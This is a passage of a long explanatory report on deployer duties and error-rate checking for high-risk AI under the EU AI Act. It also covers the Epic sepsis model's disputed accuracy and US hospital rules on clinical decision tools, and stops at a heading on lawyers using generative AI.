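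Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements", such as the ones on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't skip its tests just because a person will check the results.

### What the instructions must disclose

The deployer learns about the tests from the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires these to state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider tested it against, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. They must also describe the oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. "When appropriate", they must include how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data.

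NEC gave South Wales Police much less than this. A provider in NEC's position would probably have to give error rates by sex and ethnicity, because it is hard to see when they would be inappropriate for software that picks people out of a crowd. It could perhaps still refuse to disclose the exact make-up of its training data, since the text lets it give input specifications "or" other relevant information.

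An accuracy figure can be nearly useless if the metric is poorly chosen. If 2% of benefit claims contain an irregularity, a tool that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. A provider that reported only this percentage would arguably breach the Act, which calls for relevant metrics. But Article 13 does not mention the false positive rate or sensitivity, so a buyer should ask for both, at the cut-off it intends to use.

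### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter as much as training. A junior official lacks authority if they need a manager's signature to depart from a score they know is doubtful, and lacks support if they have only four minutes for each file.

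A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty covers the data the deployer feeds into the tool, not the data used to train the model. For example, if the instructions are written for three years of income records and an office holds only one year, the office can discover the mismatch before it starts using the tool.

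The deployer must then monitor the system according to the instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's rules on internal governance. A deployer that has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when people use it as instructed, must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An organisation that never measures errors will rarely have such a reason, so the duty to suspend depends heavily on what the instructions tell deployers to monitor.

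### Must the deployer carry out the provider's oversight measures?

The Act's text gives some support to the criticism that providers must specify oversight measures which deployers need not implement. Article 14 refers to measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which sounds like a suggestion, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities.

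Article 26 as a whole, however, does not support the criticism. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that the deployer will implement them. Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to contain the oversight measures. If the instructions for a benefits tool require a trained officer to read the whole file before opening an investigation, an office that lets officers act on the score alone breaches Article 26. The office may still decide which officers read the files and how to schedule their work.

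A milder version of the criticism is right. The provider may rely entirely on measures built into the product, which leaves the deployer with no specific measures to carry out. It may also write an instruction as loose as "a qualified person should review all outputs", which leaves the deployer to decide how long a review takes and what evidence the reviewer sees. Providers have a commercial reason to keep these instructions light, because a tool that needs an hour of expert attention per case is harder to sell. The deployer would still have a general duty to assign competent and properly supported people.

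### The assessment before first use

*Article 27* also requires some deployers to do a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, a written account of how using a system may affect people's rights, before they first use it. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do one for any Annex III use except critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also do one. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not have to, and neither does a public hospital whose diagnostic software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

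The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

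The deployer sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but does not have to wait for approval. It must update the assessment when something in it changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already carried out. This saves work, but it also lets one city adopt another's assessment even though their residents differ.

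None of the six items mentions an error rate. The fourth comes closest, because the risk of a false accusation depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Deployers will have to use an official template. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act, published a draft. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft as a set of questions that follow the six items in order. An explanatory notice gives guidance on how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has asked for deployers to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials should show whether an ordinary public office can answer the question about specific harms from the instructions it receives, or will answer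 only in general terms.

Data protection law already requires a similar document, a data protection impact assessment, for risky uses of personal data, and deployers must use the provider's Article 13 information when they write it. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of that document, or copy them, instead of repeating the analysis. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released a free program to help with this. The program rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, also from Catalonia, combines both assessments in one 64-page form. Forms like these can help an office remember to consider a risk, but the office still needs a source for the figures it enters.

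### AI literacy

Article 4 is already in force and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller companies in particular.

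The change matters more for tools outside the high-risk class than for high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires high-risk systems to have competent and trained overseers, and the amendment did not change that requirement. When officials use a general chatbot to summarise correspondence, for example, Article 4 may be the only provision of the Act that bears on whether they know how often the summaries are wrong.

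### Relying on the provider's error rates

Most of the Act's wording suggests that deployers may rely on the provider's figures. Articles 10 and 15 make the provider responsible for data and accuracy. Lawmakers spelled out what they wanted deployers to verify. Under Article 26(8), for example, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds the system missing from the EU's database, but the Act has no similar instruction about error rates.

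The 2026 amendments also do not require deployers to test for bias. To find out whether a tool makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, a deployer needs to know people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough and that nobody else gets access to the restricted data. The ban on outside access may make it awkward to hire an independent tester. The lawmakers added that the paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, whereas South Wales Police lost its case because it had not looked.

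Another amendment concerns companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one and so become its provider. The original provider must normally tell these companies about known limitations and failures, and give them technical access for testing and validation. The Act gives ordinary deployers no such access, which suggests that it doesn't expect them to repeat the provider's tests.

There are also textual arguments for the other side. The Article 27 assessment must cover the people likely to be affected "in the specific context", and the provider's information is only something to take into account. Article 13 requires the provider to disclose the circumstances that reduce accuracy, which would serve little purpose if deployers did not have to compare those circumstances with their own. The duty on input data requires a similar comparison. An overseer who does not know whether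 the stated error rate applies locally can hardly understand the system's limitations.

These arguments support a duty to check whether the provider's figures fit the deployer's circumstances. On this reading, if a provider reports a 5% false positive rate in its own tests, the deployer may accept that figure unless it has reason to doubt it, but may not assume that the rate will be the same among its own claimants, patients or applicants. It must compare the test population with its own and record its conclusion, but it can do this without running the tool. Deployers outside Article 27, such as most private employers, have a lighter duty because nothing obliges them to record the comparison.

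This is the more natural reading, but no court has tested it because the duties do not yet apply. The Commission may settle the question before a court does, since the amendments require it to publish guidelines on Article 26. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that more guidelines will follow those on classification.

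Other laws may also require more of deployers, because Article 26 leaves in place their other duties under EU and national law, including those on equality and data protection. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before a public body uses it. The provider's duties, by contrast, are the same throughout the EU, because their main purpose is to let products circulate freely. If that is correct, a country could require its welfare offices to test tools locally but could not require providers to meet a higher accuracy standard than the Act's.

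The EDPS's warning against relying on reviewers instead of testing also goes further than the Act, but it does not bind cities or companies, which the EDPS does not supervise.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the classification

These duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Annex III list, even if it only advises an official. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. Oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet, so it would be circular to let a provider avoid the requirements by promising oversight.

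The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose, and Data Protection Report sets out the four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. However, a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling broadly means using personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

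Several of the draft's examples concern public benefits. A chatbot that gives a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, provided that the handler reviews the information. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular applicant's entitlement is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. A system that flags benefit applications for investigation because of irregularities or signs of fraud is also high-risk, even though a human case handler then takes over. The Commission reasons that the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension, whatever the handler later decides.

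The Commission has the better argument, because investigating a claim usually means investigating whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit. A provider could still object that selecting a claim for investigation is not the same as evaluating eligibility. It might also cite Annex III's exclusion for systems that detect financial fraud, but that exclusion appears in the entry on credit scoring, not the one on public benefits. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and would not bind a court even in their final form.

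### A welfare office buys a ranking tool

Suppose a city's welfare office buys a tool that scores and ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to contain an irregularity. Investigators will open a file on every claim above a certain score. The provider first put the tool on the market in 2028, so the transitional rules do not apply. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, the tool is high-risk, and it does not qualify for the exemptions because it scores individuals from their personal data.

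Before the tool ranks the first claim, the office must:

- find the system in the EU database, and register its own use of it
- read the instructions and arrange its work so that staff will follow them, including the oversight measures
- appoint overseers who have the training, authority and time to disagree with the ranking
- check that the claim data it will feed in are relevant and sufficiently representative
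- complete the fundamental rights impact assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority
- complete a data protection impact assessment where data protection law requires one, using the provider's information
- take measures to support the AI literacy of everyone who will work with the tool

The deployer also needs to be ready to monitor the tool, store its logs, and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them, since these duties apply as soon as ranking begins.

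The Act does not expressly require the office to run the tool on its own past claims, obtain the training data, commission an independent audit or measure error rates for each ethnic group. The office does not need anyone's permission. It also does not need two people to confirm each flag, because the Act requires that only for remote biometric identification.

Suppose the instructions report a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, from a test in which 10% of the claims were irregular. The office receives 20,000 claims a year, and random checks in the past found irregularities in about 2% of them. Even if both of the provider's rates hold exactly, the outcome will be very different from the one in the test:

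| Out of 20,000 claims | 10% irregular, as in the test | 2% irregular, as in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims flagged | 1,200 | 240 |
| Correct claims flagged | 900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 20% |

Four in five investigations would be of people whose claims were in order, and some of those people might wait longer for their money as a result. An office that had read only the test report would instead expect most investigations to find something wrong. The office probably could not describe the "specific risks of harm" in its impact assessment without making an estimate like this, which takes a few minutes and needs no access to the software. The estimate could lead the office to choose a higher cut-off, to promise that payments will continue during an investigation, or not to buy the tool.

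The calculation relies on the provider's rates, which the office can check with a local test. If investigators fully examined 500 randomly chosen claims and the office then ran them through the tool, it could expect about 490 correct claims and 10 irregular ones. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the 490, the true false positive rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to be useful. Ten irregular claims are too few to estimate sensitivity well. If the tool caught six of them, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Measuring differences between groups would require an even larger sample. Using old case files would take less work, but if the office investigated only claims that had looked suspicious, the files will not show how the tool treats the others.

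So there is a reasonable argument against requiring every small office to run such a test. Larger cities could do it more easily, or several could share the cost if their claimants are similar. The amended Act also lets a provider test a high-risk system in real conditions with a prospective deployer before selling it, and a city with some bargaining power could ask to take part. The city could also write a local test into the purchase contract, with a right to withdraw if the results are much worse than the stated ones.

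Once the tool is in use, the investigators' reviews will show how many flagged claims were irregular. If the share is far below expectation, the office has good reason to contact the provider. The office would have to keep investigating some randomly chosen claims to find irregular ones that the tool ranked near the bottom. That is worth doing, although Article 26 requires it only if the provider's instructions do.

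### When the deployer builds the tool itself

The office could lose the right to rely on a provider by legally becoming the provider itself. Data Protection Report lists several ways this can happen to an organisation that did not develop a system, including putting its own name on the product, modifying it substantially, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If an official asked an ordinary chatbot to rank the week's claims by how suspicious they look, the office could take on the provider's duties on data, accuracy and documentation without having any test results for that task. A rule about which tools staff may use on claims is a sensible precaution.

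AI agents make this easier to do by accident, since a small team can now build one from a general model in an afternoon. The blog gives the example of an agent that sifts CVs. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so an organisation can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents, each with a harmless task.

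Article 14 requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service. With a tool that produces one score per claim, a person can look at the score and then decide. An agent might read a claim, search other databases, write to the claimant's employer and draft a decision, all before anyone reviews its work. Useful oversight of such an agent therefore requires deciding in advance which databases it may search, which actions need a person's approval, and what state it leaves a case in when somebody stops it.

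*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Article 14 does not require such a list, but it does require oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. For a benefits agent, the simplest way to comply may be to restrict it to actions the provider can test.

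## Hospitals and clinicians: the Epic sepsis model and the rules on clinical AI

The EU's AI Act will let deployers rely heavily on the error rates that providers give them. Many American hospitals already did so with a program that predicts *sepsis*, an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, but in 2021 researchers at the health system Michigan Medicine tested it on their own patients and reported that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

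### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so managers have another reason to want a warning system.

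Epic Systems, the program's provider, sells electronic health records, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula that weighted facts from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and combined them into a risk score. If the score passed a threshold the hospital had set, the software could alert a doctor or nurse. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

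The model was easy to adopt because hospitals that used Epic's records did not have to connect a separate product. Epic stated in its information sheet that the model could tell a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals, and noticed how little software companies disclosed about their tools. His health system had a licence for the sepsis model but no independent evidence of how well it worked.

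### The test at Michigan Medicine

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues applied the model to the records of all adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, according to the NHLBI, the federal heart, lung and blood institute. The researchers identified sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, using a reference standard that drew on criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

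| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives a sensitivity of 33%, a false positive rate of 17%, and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff who examined each patient at the first alert would have had to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, they would have had to examine 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

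The Michigan team also measured the model's *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan team found 63%.

Singh attributed the gap mainly to how each side defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. The Michigan team did not count scores that came after a clinician had acted.

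This is a problem of validity, like using cost to measure need in programs that select patients for extra care. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens said that she and her colleagues suspected that the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicions. A hospital that checked the model against Epic's definition could have obtained good results even if the model mostly flagged cases doctors already knew about.

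### Why answering alerts would not have exposed the missed cases

Reviewing every alert without error would have shown staff that about seven in eight were false, but it would not have revealed the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, because they never triggered an alert.

Hospitals can find missed cases more easily than the police in Cardiff, whose system deleted the data of everyone it did not flag. Patients who trigger no alert remain in the hospital, and doctors go on treating them. About 60% of the patients the model missed received antibiotics in time anyway, so their doctors evidently suspected an infection. But a doctor treating a septic patient has no particular reason to check whether the model issued an alert, and a single missed alert would be little evidence of the model's sensitivity. To measure that, someone has to compare the scores with the diagnoses across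 many patients.

That comparison doesn't have to be large. In the Michigan data, about one in 18 patients without an alert had sepsis. A hospital that checked the records of 200 of these patients at random could have expected to find about 11 missed cases, enough to show that something was wrong. The same check would take thousands of records for a rarer condition or a more sensitive tool.

### Epic's reply

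Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alerts. Epic added that customers had "complete transparency" into the model and that each health system needed to set its own thresholds.

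Its point about thresholds explains some of the false alerts, but not the low sensitivity, since the model would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases at a higher threshold. It also does not explain the low AUC, which summarises the model's performance across all thresholds.

Epic also made a stronger argument, that the model exists to catch patients whom clinicians overlook. In the Michigan data, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. It missed roughly 680 others who had not received them in time, so it caught about a fifth of the patients who most needed it and generated about 38 alerts for each one. A well-staffed hospital might accept that tradeoff. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

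Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. But if the model needs local calibration to work well, a hospital cannot rely on figures from elsewhere and has more reason to test it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

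### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model. Hospitals can also adjust the new version using their own past records.

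The new version is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version on the same patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

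| Health system | Cut-off | False positive rate | Patients with sepsis | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |

A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. MetroHealth had the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than of Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how the model performs at a hospital that skips this step.

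These figures also leave some patients out. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until the results of a routine blood count arrive. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The measured accuracy of the model also depends on what the tester counts as one prediction. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so it can produce hundreds of scores during a long hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the revised model, found an AUC of 86% when it counted each stay once and 62% when it counted each score separately. Counting each score separately also showed about 24 false alerts for every true one. A buyer who saw only the 86% figure would badly underestimate the work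 of responding to alerts.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally before deploying it. They wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model.

### A federal duty to look for discrimination

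Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule under that section, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term covers anything that supports a clinical decision, even a paper chart. It does not cover software for scheduling, staffing or medical coding.

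The rule prohibits discrimination. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, hospitals also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using those tools will discriminate. The duty covers most clinical models, since most use age or sex. It might not cover a tool that uses only proxies for these traits, such as past spending or a postcode, but the ban on discrimination would still apply.

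How much effort is reasonable depends on the hospital. In explaining the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government mentions the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the civil rights office, which enforces the rule, accepts that a hospital may not know what data the developer used. A hospital with reason to suspect a problem should consult public sources or ask the developer.

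The American rule resembles the equality duty in Bridges, since a hospital has to look for the problem before anyone proves it exists. But it is weaker in that it does not plainly require a test. A small hospital that asked the developer sensible questions and read the published studies would have a good argument that it had made reasonable efforts.

The duty also concerns discrimination, not accuracy in general. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity in the revised sepsis model beyond what the groups' different sepsis rates would explain. A hospital could therefore satisfy section 92.210 with a tool whose alerts are wrong three times out of four.

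The Code of Federal Regulations, as published on eCFR, still contained the Section 1557 regulations in July 2026. In October, another federal office treated the nondiscrimination rule as a continuing safeguard when it explained why it was abolishing one of its own rules.

### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December 2026

The office in question is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 *source attributes*, a kind of label for the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including:

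- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and population, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Software companies also had to manage the risks of these tools. The rule did not require hospitals to read the label or test anything, but a hospital could have used the label to check how the developer had validated a sepsis model before switching it on. That would not have replaced a test on the hospital's own patients, since the label mostly contains the developer's own findings.

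ONC proposed to abolish the label along with many other requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, abolishes the label. The proposal had listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the office cut 14 and revised seven. The requirements for source attributes and risk management remain in force until 28 December.

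ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some pointed out that its real readers are the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software. ONC is probably right that doctors don't read about training data while on shift, but the committees do their work before a tool goes live, so low use at the bedside is poor evidence that the labels were useless.

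The decision also weakens the safeguards that ONC cited. A hospital's efforts under Section 1557 depend partly on what the developer tells it, and the developer will soon not have to tell it as much. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one software company may find it harder.

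Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals keep a record of every alert that staff override, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI tools help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. Reviewing the AI's output was therefore useful, and without the records nobody would have known how often the AI was wrong to withhold approval. The figures do not show how many of the requests the AI approved should have been denied.

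### The FDA exemption for software a clinician can check

The FDA evaluates many medical devices before companies may sell them, and software can count as a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from the definition, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a product has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
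2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review independently the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out programs like qXR, which reads chest X-rays. For much other software, the outcome depends on the fourth condition, whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind each recommendation. If so, the developer does not need FDA review before selling the product. Congress in effect let clinicians' review of the output replace a regulator's evaluation.

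This is sensible for some software. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and displays the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied. A pharmacist can read the guideline and redo the calculation in a minute. That check provides evidence independent of the program, so an FDA review of every such calculator would add little.

A doctor cannot, however, judge a statistical risk score just by checking its inputs. A program could display the temperature, pulse and laboratory results behind a sepsis score, and a doctor could confirm that each was correct. The doctor still could not tell whether the formula gives each fact the right weight, or how often patients with the same score turn out to have sepsis. Finding that out requires data from many patients. The fourth condition also offers no protection against missed cases, because when the program fails to flag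 a patient with sepsis, there is no recommendation whose basis a doctor could review.

The FDA seems to recognise some of these limits. Its current guidance treats urgency as a reason a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently. An earlier version dealt with urgent decisions under the third condition, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving them to the fourth did not change the agency's overall approach. National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the same guidance as a response to automation bias, and experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that the concern is justified.

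An alert that prompts a nurse to act on possible sepsis within the hour seems urgent in the ordinary sense, so it would probably fail the fourth condition and need FDA review. But the guidance does not define a time-critical decision, and it does not bind developers or the courts. A tool that used the same formula to update a daily list of patients at risk might be treated differently.

The exemption is still in force in late 2026 because it is part of the statute. The FDA issued new guidance on it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. A transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), shows that the agency replaced that guidance on 29 January.

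ONC left the safety of algorithms to the FDA, but Congress had already exempted many of these tools from FDA regulation. Nonalgorithmic concludes that once the labels are gone, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum left for exempt tools.

### What professional bodies ask of the individual clinician

Professional bodies have mostly left the clinician responsible for the decision about the patient and made the institution responsible for choosing and testing the tool.

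The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 under which a doctor's duty is mainly to review the AI's output. A doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected them.

In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance advising hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, assess tools for risk and bias, and monitor their quality in use. The American College of Radiology runs a programme that recognises imaging departments for keeping an inventory of their algorithms, documenting how they selected them and monitoring their performance. Both the guidance and the programme are voluntary.

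Medical defence organisations advise and represent doctors facing complaints or lawsuits, so they have an interest in telling their members to be careful. Martin Brand advises one of them, Medical Protection, which has members in several countries. His *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (2026) goes further than the medical boards' guidance on what a doctor should do before using a tool. He tells doctors to check that a product suits the task and to look for external validation. He also tells them to find out whether error rates are available and audit some of the results, or to ensure that their organisation is doing so and keeps them informed.

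The alternative in that last piece of advice matters because a doctor working alone can rarely measure a tool's reliability. A doctor who looked after 300 inpatients a year at Michigan would see about 20 cases of sepsis, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 33% from one of 50%, even with perfect records.

Companies make some claims about their tools that no doctor can check. Brand cites Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a program that drafts clinical notes and claimed that fewer than 0.001% of its outputs contained invented or misleading information. Texas authorities concluded that this figure was too low and took action against the company. To support a rate of one in 100,000 with reasonable confidence, someone would have to read about 300,000 notes and find no errors. A doctor could still usefully ask how the company arrived at its figure.

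Asking for external validation is more practical. Brand mentions a systematic review in which 81% of radiology algorithms performed worse on data from outside the site where they were developed, and 24% performed substantially worse. A doctor who learns that no external study exists has good reason to treat the provider's figures as optimistic and to ask the hospital for a local test.

### Which hospitals test their tools

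The best-known study of local testing is *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025). They analysed the American Hospital Association's survey for 2023, in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate their models for accuracy, and 44% had used such data to evaluate them for bias.

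Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. But poorer, independent hospitals that buy their models are among those with the most reason to test, since developers often build models on data from large health systems whose patients may be quite different from theirs.

These figures may overstate how much hospitals knew, because hospitals reported them themselves and could count anything from a full validation study to a quick look at last month's alerts as an "evaluation". They also cover the period before the source attributes and the detailed Section 1557 duties took effect, so practice may have improved since. But Wong and colleagues, who cite the survey, still described health systems in 2026 as commonly adopting sepsis tools without validating them internally.

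Cost is one explanation for the lower rate of testing for bias, and sample size is probably another. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 3% of them with sepsis, has about 90 cases a year to test a model on. That is enough for a rough estimate of the model's overall sensitivity, but if one ethnic group makes up a tenth of the patients, only about nine of those cases come from that group.

A hospital can at least run such a test on past records, which usually show what happened to patients whether or not software flagged them. Hospitals still need analysts to do the work. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector wants the federal health department to help evaluate AI tools. If small hospitals pooled their data, they could measure differences between groups that none of them could detect alone, although each would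 still have to find its own cut-off.

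## Lawyers using generative AI: testing the tool or verifying every answer

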